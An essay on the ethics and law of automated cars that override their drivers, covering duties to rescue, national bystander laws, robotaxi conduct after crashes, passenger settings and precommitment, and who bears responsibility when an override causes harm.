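John's car tries to make him do something good, whereas speed limiters and alcohol interlocks prevent a driver from doing something harmful. He is driving home after working late and would rather pass the wreck than stop to help, which he knows is his duty. The dashboard warns him that an emergency procedure is about to begin. The car then disables his controls, parks, calls for help and orders him out. He gets out because he has no choice by now and is starting to realise how serious the crash is.

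Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are "not necessarily campaigning" for such cars, and they expect reasonable people to disagree about which reasons a car should act on.

Unlike Lucy's car, which served her own plan, John's car defeats his plan to benefit whoever is in the wreck. He has not misjudged the road, and pressing the accelerator is a sensible way to get home. The car enforces a legal duty because the two-rule algorithm ranks that duty above John's plans, whatever they are. A defender could say that the car also serves a goal John would endorse on reflection, since he is a decent man who would be ashamed of himself in the morning, and that may be true, but the design does not depend on it.

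Stopping to help also requires John himself to act. A speed limiter achieves its purpose once the car slows down, but stopping John's car does little for people who need someone to free them or treat their injuries, and the car can't make him do either.

### Four premises

The argument for stopping John can be set out as follows:

1. People have a duty to help someone in serious danger if they can do so at little cost.
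2. John has that duty when he reaches the wreck.
3. The car can tell that he has it.
4. Disabling his controls and pulling over is a fitting way to enforce it.

Peter Singer made the best-known case for the first premise in 1972. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He can wade in and pull the child out, though his clothes will get muddy, and almost everybody agrees that he should. Singer explained this judgement with the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He then argued that people in rich countries must give far more to famine relief, since the principle applies regardless of distance or how many other people could help.

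Many people accept Singer's judgement about the pond but resist his conclusion about famine. John's case needs only a narrow duty to help someone close by in an emergency, when helping takes little sacrifice. A carmaker would have good reason not to enforce anything broader, since under Singer's full principle a car might have grounds to drive John to a blood bank.

### Whether John has the duty, and whether the car can tell

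The pond is an imperfect comparison for John's situation because John knows less. The man at the pond can see the child and knows that the water is shallow, while John sees only a smoking car at night. The people in it may be badly hurt, or they may have walked away before he arrived. Lucy was driving home at about the same time and may already be helping them.

The risk to John is uncertain too. If the fog limits visibility to 30 metres, a driver travelling at 80 kilometres an hour would reach him about 1.4 seconds after he came into view. *Erste Hilfe*, by the German motoring club ACE, advises people at a crash to protect themselves and watch the traffic. It recommends placing a warning triangle 100 metres behind the crash on a country road and 150 to 400 metres behind it on a motorway. Walking that far in fog might prevent a second collision, but John would risk being hit as well as getting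 his clothes muddy.

John might also have a small child in the back, whom he would have to leave in a car parked beside moving traffic. A passenger might be on the way to hospital. A woman driving alone might reasonably suspect that someone had staged the crash to rob her. Any of these facts could remove the duty to get out, though not the duty to call for help.

Most of these facts concern people, and a car's sensors are much better at detecting objects. They might detect a crushed bonnet or smoke but not whether anybody is trapped. Suppose a car encounters 1,000 vehicles that could be wrecks, and in 20 of them somebody needs help that nobody is giving. If the car recognises 95 per cent of those cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it will stop for 19 real emergencies and 49 false ones, so almost three-quarters of its stops will be needless.

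If each needless stop takes ten minutes, drivers lose about eight hours in total, or 26 minutes for each real emergency. Many people would consider that a small loss for a chance to save a life. The danger of stopping is harder to accept, because a car parked beside a busy road can cause another crash. If 30 cars running the same software pass a wreck before the ambulance arrives, all 30 might pull over, unless the first can signal to the rest that somebody has stopped.

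John's car does have one advantage over Lucy's. It has time to slow down and ask whether there is any reason he can't stop. He could lie, but his answer would give the car information it couldn't get any other way.

### Whether it is right to force him

Even if John would be wrong to drive on, it may be wrong to stop him. Jeremy Waldron argued in 1981 that people can have a right to do what is morally wrong. In one of his examples, a lottery winner spends all the money on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a deserving charity. Others may criticise him but not interfere. If rights protected only morally good choices, they would leave people little room to choose.

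Waldron was defending choices that shape a person's life, such as decisions about politics, friends and money. John's reluctance to lose half an hour of his evening does not seem to be a choice of that kind. Mill thought society could rightly compel certain acts for the benefit of others, such as saving a life. He added that compelling people to prevent harm requires more caution than stopping them from causing it.

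In one respect, the case for prevention is stronger for John's car than for a speed limiter. Most speeding trips injure nobody, so a fine afterwards can deter speeding with little harm to anyone. If John drives past someone who is bleeding to death, a fine comes too late to save that person.

Compelled help can still be useful, even though John deserves no credit for it. Pressure on a wound slows the bleeding whatever his motive, and the injured person has little reason to care about his character. But John may not help at all. If the car releases the controls after a few minutes, he can wait until then. If it releases them only after he has helped, it must assess his first aid, and it could hold him there for as long as it judges his help inadequate.

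A short stop avoids much of this problem. The car could pull over for a minute, tell John what it has detected and then let him leave. In the story he begins to understand the crash only after the car has stopped, so a minute might be enough to change his mind. The car would be enforcing a duty to look, which is easier to justify than enforcing a duty to give first aid.

### What the law requires of a bystander

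In Germany, John could be committing an offence by driving on. Section 323c of the Criminal Code, in the translation published by juris, applies to anyone who fails to help in an accident or emergency when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected, particularly when the person could help without substantial danger and without breaching other important duties. The maximum penalty is a year in prison or a fine. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* discusses a case in which a court fined people 2,400 to 3,600 euros for ignoring an elderly man lying unconscious in a bank.

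French law is harsher. In a parliamentary question, *Soins en urgence à des personnes accidentées sur la voie publique*, Brugnera (2018) asked the government whether it should give rescuers more legal protection. The justice ministry's reply cites article 223-6 of the Penal Code, which sets a penalty of up to five years in prison and a fine of 75,000 euros for people who deliberately fail to help someone in danger when they could do so without risk to themselves or others. The article lets people either act themselves or get help, but the ministry notes that courts require both when necessary. The ministry declined to change the law because rescuers do not have to succeed and those who act calmly and rationally are not at fault.

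English common law and most American states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, lists the main exceptions. A person may have a duty to act because of a contract, as a lifeguard does, or because of a special relationship, such as parent and child. The duty also applies to someone who caused the danger or who is required to act by a specific law, such as one on mandatory reporting.

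Goodall adds that a person who voluntarily begins a rescue must continue it, because other people may have stayed away as a result. The same problem can arise when John's car stops, even if no court would find that he had begun a rescue. Drivers who see hazard lights beside the wreck may assume that someone is helping and drive on. If John then does nothing to help, the stop will have made the victims worse off.

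*The Duty to Aid Under Jewish and American Law* (2001) counted eight American states that had passed limited duty-to-aid statutes over the previous thirty years. Their details vary. Minnesota Statutes' *Good Samaritan Law* (2025) requires reasonable assistance from a person at the scene of an emergency who knows that someone has suffered, or is exposed to, grave physical harm. Rhode Island General Laws' *Duty to assist* (1984) is worded almost identically but allows a prison sentence. Vermont Statutes Online's *Emergency medical care* does not apply if other people are already helping.

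| Place | When a person is excused | Maximum penalty | Whether calling for help is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Help is unnecessary or unreasonable to expect, for instance because of substantial danger | One year in prison or a fine | Only if nothing more is necessary and reasonable |
| France | Helping would put the person or others at risk | Five years in prison and €75,000 | Not if personal help is also necessary |
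| Minnesota | Helping would endanger the person or others | A petty misdemeanor | It may be |
| Rhode Island | Helping would endanger the person or others | Six months in prison, $500, or both | Depends on what is "reasonable" |
| Vermont | Helping would be dangerous or conflict with important duties, or others are helping | $100 | Depends on what is "reasonable" |
| England and most US states | There is no general duty | None | No call is required |

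A carmaker that wanted to enforce the law would therefore have to make John's car behave differently from state to state. In a state with no duty to assist, the carmaker would be enforcing its own moral opinion. Even in Vermont, which has such a duty, the maximum penalty for wilfully refusing to help is a $100 fine, so it is hard to argue that the legislature considered the duty important enough to justify taking away a driver's controls.

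### A driver who was part of the crash

John's duties would be much stronger if he had been involved in the crash instead of only coming across the wreck. The German road-safety campaign Gib Acht im Verkehr (2020) tells drivers who are involved to stop immediately, secure the scene, find out what happened and help the injured. It separately reminds everyone else of their duty under section 323c. The traffic rule for those involved, reproduced in *StVO für Kinder, Teil 14*, also requires them to give their details on request and to stay until others can establish who they are and what part they played.

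According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Verkehrsstrafrecht 6*, teaching material on German traffic offences, a driver counts as involved in a crash if, judged by how things appeared at the time, they may have contributed to it, even if they were not at fault. Leaving too early is a separate offence under section 142 of the Criminal Code. Calling an ambulance and driving away would not satisfy these duties, because the driver also has to stay and identify themselves.

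An Austrian traffic provision published by JUSLINE requires a witness to give reasonable help to the injured if those directly responsible for arranging it have not done so. A witness who is unable to help must promptly get someone else to do it.

Common-law countries also impose duties on drivers involved in an accident. In Britain, the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires a driver to stop after an accident that injures someone else and to give their details to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking, but it does not require first aid. American states commonly require more. In California, an involved driver must give injured people reasonable assistance, including arranging transport to a doctor if they clearly need treatment or ask to be taken.

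An override that keeps an involved driver at the scene is much easier to defend than the one in John's story. The driver may have helped to cause the danger, and nearly every legal system forbids them to leave. The car can also detect more easily that the duty applies, because the sensors that trigger its airbags register a serious collision directly. The override would still need an exception for a driver escaping a fire or an attack, and could let that driver move a short distance to safety.

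### Calling for help instead

An emergency call is the obvious alternative to making a bystander stop. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to carry eCall, a system that phones the emergency number 112 and sends the car's location after a serious crash. People in the car can also press a button to make the call, so a passing driver can report somebody else's accident. The wrecked car in John's story might have called for help before he arrived.

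John loses nothing if his car calls an emergency dispatcher while it drives past. A false alarm takes up the dispatcher's time but doesn't make anyone stop at the side of the road. The dispatcher may know whether someone has already reported the crash, and can ask John what he sees. If the nearest ambulance is 20 minutes away, the dispatcher can tell him so and ask him to stop. Most people would find it harder to refuse a person who knows what is needed than to ignore a recording.

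But a call can't clear anyone's airway or keep them warm. Brugnera put the chance of surviving a life-threatening emergency on a public road in France at around 4 per cent, and suggested that volunteers near the scene could improve it. Her question gives no source for the figure, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Some injuries kill people before an ambulance can reach them, and only someone already there can prevent that.

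An automatic call also leaves John's legal position unclear. Under the German provision, he probably doesn't have to make a second call once an ambulance is on its way, because it is no longer necessary, but he may still have to dress a wound or warn traffic. In France, a driver who assumes that the car's call fulfils his own duty to help could face a heavy fine.

If John is only a bystander, the car should probably slow down enough for him to see the wreck, then call emergency services and connect him to the dispatcher. If he still wants to drive on, it should let him. Forcing him to stop would probably produce only a little more help, since a driver who refuses a dispatcher's request is unlikely to be of much use at the roadside. He could still be prosecuted wherever the law requires him to help.

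### When nobody is driving

In a robotaxi, the passenger may be the only person near the wreck. Section 323c applies to anyone who can help, including passengers. But a passenger cannot press the brake, so the car may drive on even though they want to help, which is the opposite of John's problem.

Section 323c also punishes people who obstruct someone who wants to help. An engineer who left out a stop button would be hard to convict, because German criminal law requires intent unless a provision states otherwise. Still, it would be strange for a country to oblige passengers to help while approving cars that carry them past an accident. A passenger in a driverless car should be able to request a stop at an accident, and the car should stop as soon as it safely can.

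An owner who sends the car out and stays home doesn't know about the wreck and can hardly be blamed for ignoring it. The company operating a robotaxi could more plausibly have a duty to assist. Minnesota's statute defines "person" to include corporations, so the duty could in principle apply to a company. But it covers only those who are at the scene and know about the harm, and the statute does not settle whether a company is at the scene when only its car is there, or whether it knows what its cameras have recorded.

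Remote staff, who watch or advise driverless cars from a control room, can learn of an injury through a car's camera. Vermont's statute does not require a person to be at the scene, so its wording might oblige these staff to help, and they could easily and safely call an ambulance. But a duty that depends on knowledge gives companies a reason to avoid finding out about injuries. If staff see the camera footage only when a car signals for assistance, a robotaxi could pass many accidents without any human knowing. A rule requiring the company to report any serious crash that its software detects would remove that incentive.

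### Driverless cars after their own crashes

Germany passed a law on driverless cars in 2021 that divides responsibility between the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or operator, and a technical supervisor, who can shut off the automated driving or approve a manoeuvre remotely. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, point out that the law focuses on keepers rather than drivers, and that someone who wanted such a car for private use could hardly fulfil the duties. The government's bill, published by the Bundestag, assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of these cars in the foreseeable future.

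When such a car cannot safely continue, it enters a "minimal-risk condition". Under the wording a Bundestag committee recommended, the car stops in the safest possible place, either by itself or when the technical supervisor prompts it. The supervisor must then contact the occupants immediately and take the steps needed to protect traffic. A research paper from the Bundestag (2026) treats the supervisor as a new party that can be held liable.

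These duties mainly concern the occupants and the traffic around them. If the car has hit a pedestrian, the supervisor can call an ambulance, and section 323c would presumably require it, but the supervisor can't bandage the pedestrian's wounds. Keepers must also make arrangements to comply with traffic rules that don't concern driving itself. These arguably include the rules on what to do after an accident, though a keeper would need staff nearby to follow them all.

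Austria's guidance for test vehicles, AustriaTech's *Vorgehensweise nach einem Unfall mit einem automatisierten Fahrzeug* (2025), tells testers to secure the scene, take the occupants to safety, call the emergency services, and give first aid immediately if anyone is hurt. This is realistic if a trained operator is on board, but if the car is empty, only passers-by could give first aid.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge", meaning a person in the car who is able to take over, is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The Law Commission, whose recommendations led to the Act, expected the user to keep other duties, including reporting accidents. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the trip. Regulations must supply much of the detail, and the government planned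 to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

American states disagree about how far a driver's duties after a crash apply to automated vehicles. Texas requires the automated vehicle, or any human operator, to follow the ordinary rules after a collision, which include giving reasonable assistance to the injured. If nobody is in the car, the company can presumably comply only by calling for help. Florida exempts a fully autonomous vehicle from its rule on giving information and aid if the owner promptly reports the crash to the police, or if the car can alert them itself.

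California has concentrated on keeping driverless cars out of the way. Since July 2026, its emergency officials have been able to send a company a message marking an area to avoid, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. Comments on the German bill, also published by the Bundestag, include similar requests for driverless cars to clear the road for emergency vehicles and obey police signals. Once professional rescuers have arrived, keeping empty cars away is more useful than having them stop with their hazard lights on.

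A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how much help a robotaxi company can currently give after a collision. A Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and the child stood up and walked to the pavement. The company called the emergency services, and the car moved to the side of the road and stayed until the police allowed it to leave. By that account, Waymo did most of what the law would require of a human driver. But nobody from the company was there to examine the child, who would have depended on bystanders if the injuries had been worse.

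Moving to the side of the road can be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but failed to recognise that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A rule that always sends a car to the safest place to stop would carry the same risk unless the car first checks whether anyone is underneath or in front of it. After hitting a person, the car should normally stay where it is until a human has checked that it can move safely.

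### Taking a risk to shield someone else

A car can also help a stranger without requiring its occupants to do anything. Goodall imagines an automated car waiting at a pedestrian crossing when it detects a distracted driver approaching from behind at 30 miles an hour. It could avoid the collision by moving into the empty lane beside it, but the distracted driver might then hit a pedestrian on the crossing. Even after starting to brake, he would need about 40 feet to stop on a dry road. If the automated car stays where it is, it will absorb much of the impact, and its passenger will be better protected than the pedestrian.

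Goodall finds that under American common law, the car has no duty to protect the pedestrian unless the two have a special relationship. A utilitarian car would minimise total harm, so it would stay if that was the only way to save the pedestrian's life, even if the impact paralysed its passenger. Goodall thinks most people would find that unacceptable, particularly because the passenger's car did nothing wrong. On a view based on duties and rights, the car might have to help if the risk to its occupants was comparable to the risk to the pedestrian. But nobody has defined "comparable" precisely enough for an engineer to use, and Goodall suspects that the acceptable risk to the passenger is lower than the risk to the pedestrian.

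He also considers basing the car's behaviour on surveys of what people think it should do. This would make the choice easier to defend politically, but popular opinions can be unjust. In one survey he cites, people valued the lives of older pedestrians less, and a car that followed their views would discriminate by age.

A designer could define a limited duty with two thresholds. With invented numbers, the car would stay only if doing so adds less than 3 percentage points to its passenger's risk of serious injury and reduces the pedestrian's risk by at least ten times as much. If staying adds 2 points to the passenger's risk and takes 40 off the pedestrian's, the car stays. If a loaded lorry is approaching and the figures are 25 and 60, the car moves out of the way. The utilitarian car would stay in both cases. A real car would have to estimate these risks in a second or less, so it would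 sometimes expose its passenger to a collision without saving anyone.

The passenger might still object to being used as a barrier. One answer is that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, and a rule like this lowers their overall risk. This answer is less convincing to someone who drives almost everywhere.

The objection disappears if the car is empty. It should then stay and take the impact, because a damaged car matters far less than an injured pedestrian. Goodall also asks what should happen if the car starts in the next lane and could move across to block the distracted driver. Moving across is harder to justify, even for an empty car, because it causes a collision that may injure the driver, whereas a car already in his path only fails to get out of his way. It could be justified if the pedestrian would otherwise probably die, but it would require much better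 evidence than staying put, because the driver might look up and brake in time.

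## Who should set the order, and who answers for an override

Somebody has to decide how much risk a car may impose on its passenger to protect a pedestrian, and whether a passenger's hurry can ever justify crossing a painted line. Reasonable people disagree about both, and even the specialists Suryana and colleagues interviewed gave different answers about overtaking a single cyclist. The occupant, the manufacturer or the legislature could make these decisions.

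The occupant has the strongest claim to set the order when only her own goals are at stake. If Ruth would accept a ten-minute delay to avoid a tunnel, she is the one who loses the time, and nobody knows better than she does whether the detour is worth it. Her claim is much weaker when her choice endangers other people. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) consider letting drivers choose whom a car should protect in an unavoidable crash. They warn that the drivers' separate choices could add up to a system that consistently harms elderly people or cyclists, who had no say in those choices.

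The manufacturer knows how often the sensors are wrong, which few passengers could estimate, and can correct a fault in thousands of cars overnight. But Santoni de Sio and Fossa point out that engineers and companies may have neither the right nor any special competence to make personal decisions for other people. A manufacturer also has a commercial reason to favor the people who buy its cars over pedestrians.

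Santoni de Sio and Fossa lean towards letting a legislature or government make the final decision about how cars distribute harm, because a legislature represents pedestrians as well as passengers. The main objection is that a law treats everybody alike. It cannot account for Ruth's fear of tunnels, and a majority who do not enjoy driving can restrict the minority who do without losing anything themselves.

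These arguments apply to different decisions, so the legislature, the manufacturer and the occupant can share authority. The legislature can limit the risk to other people, the manufacturer can work out how to stay within that limit and publish its error rates, and the occupant can rank her own goals within the limit. This division is hardest to maintain for choices such as speed, which affect both the occupant's plans and other people's safety.

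### Three kinds of autonomy

Santoni de Sio and Fossa distinguish three things people can mean when they say a car should respect human autonomy:

- control over driving decisions, such as when to brake or overtake
- freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, for example by getting to work or visiting friends
- a say in the policies that decide what kind of transport there will be

Suppose a man of 82 drives well by day but misjudges the speed of oncoming cars after dark. At night, his car won't turn across fast traffic and takes him through a junction with traffic lights instead. The override takes one driving decision away from him, but if he would otherwise have to give up driving at night, it also gives him more freedom to live as he likes, because he can keep going to choir practice.

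The benefit depends on his alternatives. If his daughter would gladly drive him, the car restricts him and gives him little in return. Santoni de Sio and Fossa also acknowledge that many people value driving for its own sake. If he is one of them, driving himself to choir practice is part of the good life the car is supposed to support.

They conclude that the two kinds of individual autonomy are better served by different cars. Systems that keep a person involved are better for control over driving decisions, while full automation would do more for people who cannot drive or would rather read during the trip. They doubt that designers can reconcile the two within the SAE levels, and suggest looking for new ways for people and systems to share the driving. The 82-year-old's car is a modest example, since it takes away one manoeuvre and leaves him the rest.

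He may still have had no say in whether cars should work this way. Santoni de Sio and Fossa recall David Collingridge's example of officials who asked citizens where a new road should go but never whether they needed it. A transport ministry could likewise ask older drivers how a car should explain its refusals, but not whether they would prefer a better evening bus.

### Choosing the route

Every trip needs a route, even though most involve no emergency. *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy* (Fossa, 2024) examines what happens when a car chooses the route. A driver can ignore a navigation app's advice at the next turning. An automated car follows the route it has calculated, so the passenger has much less opportunity to depart from it.

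Fossa thinks this can increase a passenger's autonomy. The car has data on traffic jams and closed roads that she lacks, and it can take her to a hospital in a city she has never visited. She can also use the time for something else. But a route that serves her main aim may conflict with smaller ones. The car might use roads where cameras collect data about her, or pass particular shops because those shops paid for advertising.

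Settings can prevent some of this. Ruth could tell the car to avoid monitored roads and refuse advertising detours. Fossa points out that such preferences often depend on the circumstances. A passenger may want to avoid a neighbourhood she considers unsafe, except when she is on her way to hospital. If she were driving, she would make the exception without thinking, but a list of settings will include it only if someone thought of it beforehand.

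A passenger's preferences may also conflict with everyone else's. Suppose 1,000 cars are heading into a city, and a traffic centre sends 100 of them on a longer route. Those passengers lose three minutes each, while the other 900 save one minute each, a net gain of 600 minutes. If passengers can insist on the fastest route, most of the 100 will do so and the gain will disappear. The centre could instead rotate the detours, so that a regular commuter would save about 24 minutes over 40 trips.

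These numbers are invented, but Fossa sees the same conflict between individual settings and central traffic management. Central management could reduce congestion and pollution, though he warns that it could also expose people to surveillance. A public authority is better placed than Ruth or the manufacturer to decide whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, provided she can still get an exemption when she urgently needs one.

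### A dial instead of a wheel

A passenger who cannot steer could still decide beforehand how the car drives. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defends this idea in *No wheel but a dial* (2022). He rejects the existing arguments both for letting passengers choose and for imposing the same settings on everyone, but he uses them to work out what any good policy should achieve. He then proposes a form of passenger settings that he thinks would achieve it.

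Much of the earlier debate concerned crashes. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self‐driving cars*, begins by discussing whether everyone should have the same "ethics settings" for crashes. Passengers would notice everyday settings far more often than crash settings. A dial might control how briskly the car accelerates and how large a gap it waits for before joining a road. The law would still fix the speed limit and the minimum distance from a cyclist, whatever the passenger chose.

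Passengers also need to know what the dial changes. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, describes a hypothetical robotaxi passenger who is late for a train. The passenger selects "fastest route", but this setting affects only the choice of roads, not the car's speed or safety margins. The passenger repeatedly asks the car to hurry, but it slows down near a school, carefully passes cyclists and double-parked cars, and arrives three minutes too late for the train.

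The company was right to keep those margins, because children near a school should not face more risk when someone else leaves late. The passenger could still fairly complain about the label. If the company had explained in the app that "fastest" referred only to the route, the passenger could have booked an earlier car or taken the underground.

Another option is a car that copies its owner's driving, but this may not be what the owner wants. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They mistakenly believed that the style they preferred was how they drove. A car that copied them would therefore take more risks than they liked. Letting people try several styles would be a better way to choose how the car drives. Their preferences also varied with the situation,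 so they may need more than one setting.

### Tying oneself to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. A passenger could similarly tell the car beforehand which of his later wishes to refuse.

A gambler who hates his habit might tell his car on Sunday not to stop at the casino on Friday night, even if he asks it to. The car could not have learned this preference from his past trips. With the instruction, it can treat Friday's request as a lapse rather than a change of plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's algorithm cannot make that distinction by itself.

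Refusing him may then respect his autonomy. *Design for Human Autonomy* (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) counts agreeing to other people's guidance or interference as one way a person can govern himself. But the same man asks for the casino on Friday, and he may sincerely think he was being a prig on Sunday. The Sunday instruction should not be preferred merely because he gave it first.

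A better reason is that on Sunday he was calm, foresaw this request, and said it would come from a craving he did not want to act on. The instruction loses much of its authority if something he did not foresee has happened, such as his brother falling ill inside the casino. It also becomes less reliable over time, because people's values change. The car could let the instruction expire after three months unless he renews it.

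He also needs a way to revoke the instruction. If he can cancel it with one tap, it will not restrain him, but if he can never cancel it, the car may hold him to a decision he has genuinely abandoned. A delay is a reasonable compromise. If his cravings usually pass within two hours, a cancellation could take effect 24 hours later, since a real change of mind would probably last that long and a craving probably would not. He could also name a friend who can release him immediately.

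No advance instruction should prevent a passenger from stopping the car and getting out, because nobody can rule out beforehand that he will be ill. A gambler who has told his car not to take him to the casino can therefore still get out and take a taxi there. His instruction only makes the visit less convenient, but that may be enough to deter someone who half wants to go home.

Other people could misuse the same function. A controlling husband might instruct a car never to take his wife to her sister's house and claim that she had agreed. The car should accept such an instruction only from the person whose travel the instruction restricts. She should also be able to see every instruction in force and immediately cancel any that she did not give.

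### What public experts have recommended

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, strongly defended the driver's freedom to overrule the system. It regarded even unreasonable decisions, such as driving more aggressively or exceeding an advisory speed limit, as expressions of autonomy. It wrote that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom" and left the balance between the two to democratic decisions and fundamental rights.

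In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, who served on the commission that wrote the guidelines, recalls engineers telling its members that driving becomes less safe when humans intervene. He still thinks people must be able to switch the automation off, because they have a basic right not to submit to technology.

The commission made an exception for emergencies. If there is no time to hand over to the driver, the car may keep control until it reaches a safe state. The members were much more sceptical of permanent restrictions. They thought a general improvement in safety could not by itself justify making everyone use automated cars, which conflicts with Sparrow and Howard's proposal to ban human driving.

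Their argument about tired drivers is less convincing. They imagine a car that will not start because its driver has skipped a required break, and compare it to a care robot that forces a patient to take medicine. They argue that both people must keep the right to decide. But the comparison is weak, because a driver who falls asleep may kill somebody else, while a patient who refuses medicine mostly endangers himself. The commission is more convincing when it suggests that binding commands of this kind may be a matter for the legislature, which could hear from the people a tired driver might hit.

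The European Commission's expert group published its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, in 2020. Santoni de Sio and Fossa explain that the group made autonomy one of eight principles and asked designers to protect people's capacity "to decide about their movements" and to pursue their own idea of a good life. Fossa adds that the group recommended helping users choose their routes. The principle covers both the 82-year-old's wish to turn across traffic and his wish to get to choir practice, so a designer cannot tell from it which to favour.

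### What treaties and UN rules require

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Santoni de Sio and colleagues observe that in both this treaty and the Geneva Convention of 1949, control means one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly. On that reading, a car that ignored its driver would seem to break the Vienna Convention.

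An amendment to the Vienna Convention, in force since 2016, relaxed this. A system that influences the driving now complies if it meets the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty alone therefore does not guarantee that the driver can override the system. Under a further amendment, in force since July 2022, a vehicle using an automated driving system counts as meeting the requirement for a driver if the system complies with the rules of the country it is in. The Geneva Convention, to which the United States belongs, keeps the older wording.

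UN Regulation No. 79 requires that the driver be able to override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. For systems that keep a car in its lane, the force needed may not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. If John's autopilot counted as steering assistance, a wheel that went loose in his hands would violate the override requirement.

Existing UN regulations protect a person's power to overrule the car most strongly in cars that do the least driving. At Level 3, the driver can normally take over, but the regulation discussed earlier lets the system ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision. A driverless car may have no controls for overruling it. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a June 2026 vote on broader rules for automated driving systems. Its regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so the existing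 ones still apply in 2026.

### When an override causes harm

Suppose Lucy's car mistakes a bank of fog for a wreck, swerves, and breaks the leg of a man walking along the verge. The police may investigate Lucy first because she was legally the driver. But she was steering correctly and had no time to stop the swerve. Blaming her would put her in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for something she could not control.

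The manager who approved the threshold at which the car swerves is the person most likely to meet the tracing condition. She meets it if she knew how often the car would swerve when there was no hazard and accepted that she would have to answer for the results. If the engineers knew the false-alarm rate but nobody responsible for the decision had looked at it, the company sold a car that fails the condition.

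The manager may satisfy the condition and still deserve no blame if the threshold prevents many more injuries than it causes. Santoni de Sio and colleagues separate blame from three other kinds of responsibility: being able to explain a system's behaviour to others, to account for it publicly as an official, and to meet one's obligations to prevent harm. Even if the manager is blameless, her company should explain the swerve to the injured man and try to stop it happening again, and the officials who approved the car should be able to justify their decision.

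The German commission compares such systems to airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything it reasonably could to reduce the risk. This is fair to the manufacturer but could leave the man with the broken leg to pay for an injury caused by a system that protects other people. Compulsory insurance that pays him regardless of fault would avoid that.

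If Lucy had chosen a setting that made the car swerve earlier, she might share some responsibility. That would depend on whether the company had told her that it would also cause more false alarms.

### When the car could have stepped in

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. It relied on the operator behind the wheel to intervene, but she had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

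The operator was only partly in a moral crumple zone, because she could have braked if she had been watching. But people are poor at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and Uber had removed a system that might have compensated for this. The engineers knew what the car would not do but left emergencies to the operator. She knew she was responsible for safety but may not have realized how little the car would do without her. If so, neither she nor the engineers fully satisfied the tracing condition.

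Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a scoring method, the "evaluation cascade", meant to reveal such failures. It uses a six-point scale to rate operational control, human involvement, understanding of the system, and understanding of one's own responsibility. The method takes the highest score anyone achieves in each category, and the final result is the lowest of those four scores. The invented scores below cover the two kinds of understanding, which correspond to the two parts of the tracing condition.

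| Person | Understands the system | Understands their own responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Operator | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Highest score | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The condition requires one person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. If the other two ratings are also 6, the cascade still gives this arrangement full marks, because it combines the engineer's knowledge with the operator's sense of responsibility. Taking each person's lower score first, and then the highest of those, gives a 2, which reflects that neither person has both.

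People who can overrule the system can also become responsible for failing to do so. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) points out that a passenger with an emergency button becomes responsible for pressing it or not pressing it in every situation. That would be unfair to a passenger if the company has told her she may sleep. People who can overrule the system should have a duty to watch the road only if they have accepted that job, as Uber's operator had.

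Investigators need good records to judge either kind of case. The German commission wants cars to record who is in control and when that changes. Cars should also record any command the system refused and any serious danger it detected but did not act on. The record of those dangers matters because a failure to brake may look like an ordinary driver's mistake, while a needless swerve is obvious to everyone present.

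This difference could also distort what manufacturers build. Suppose a more sensitive braking system would prevent ten injuries a year and cause two. If courts make the manufacturer pay for the two injuries the system causes but blame drivers for the ten it would have prevented, the manufacturer saves money by leaving the system out, and eight more people are injured each year. A legislature could require the system in every new car, or make manufacturers share the cost of injuries that a reasonable override would have prevented.
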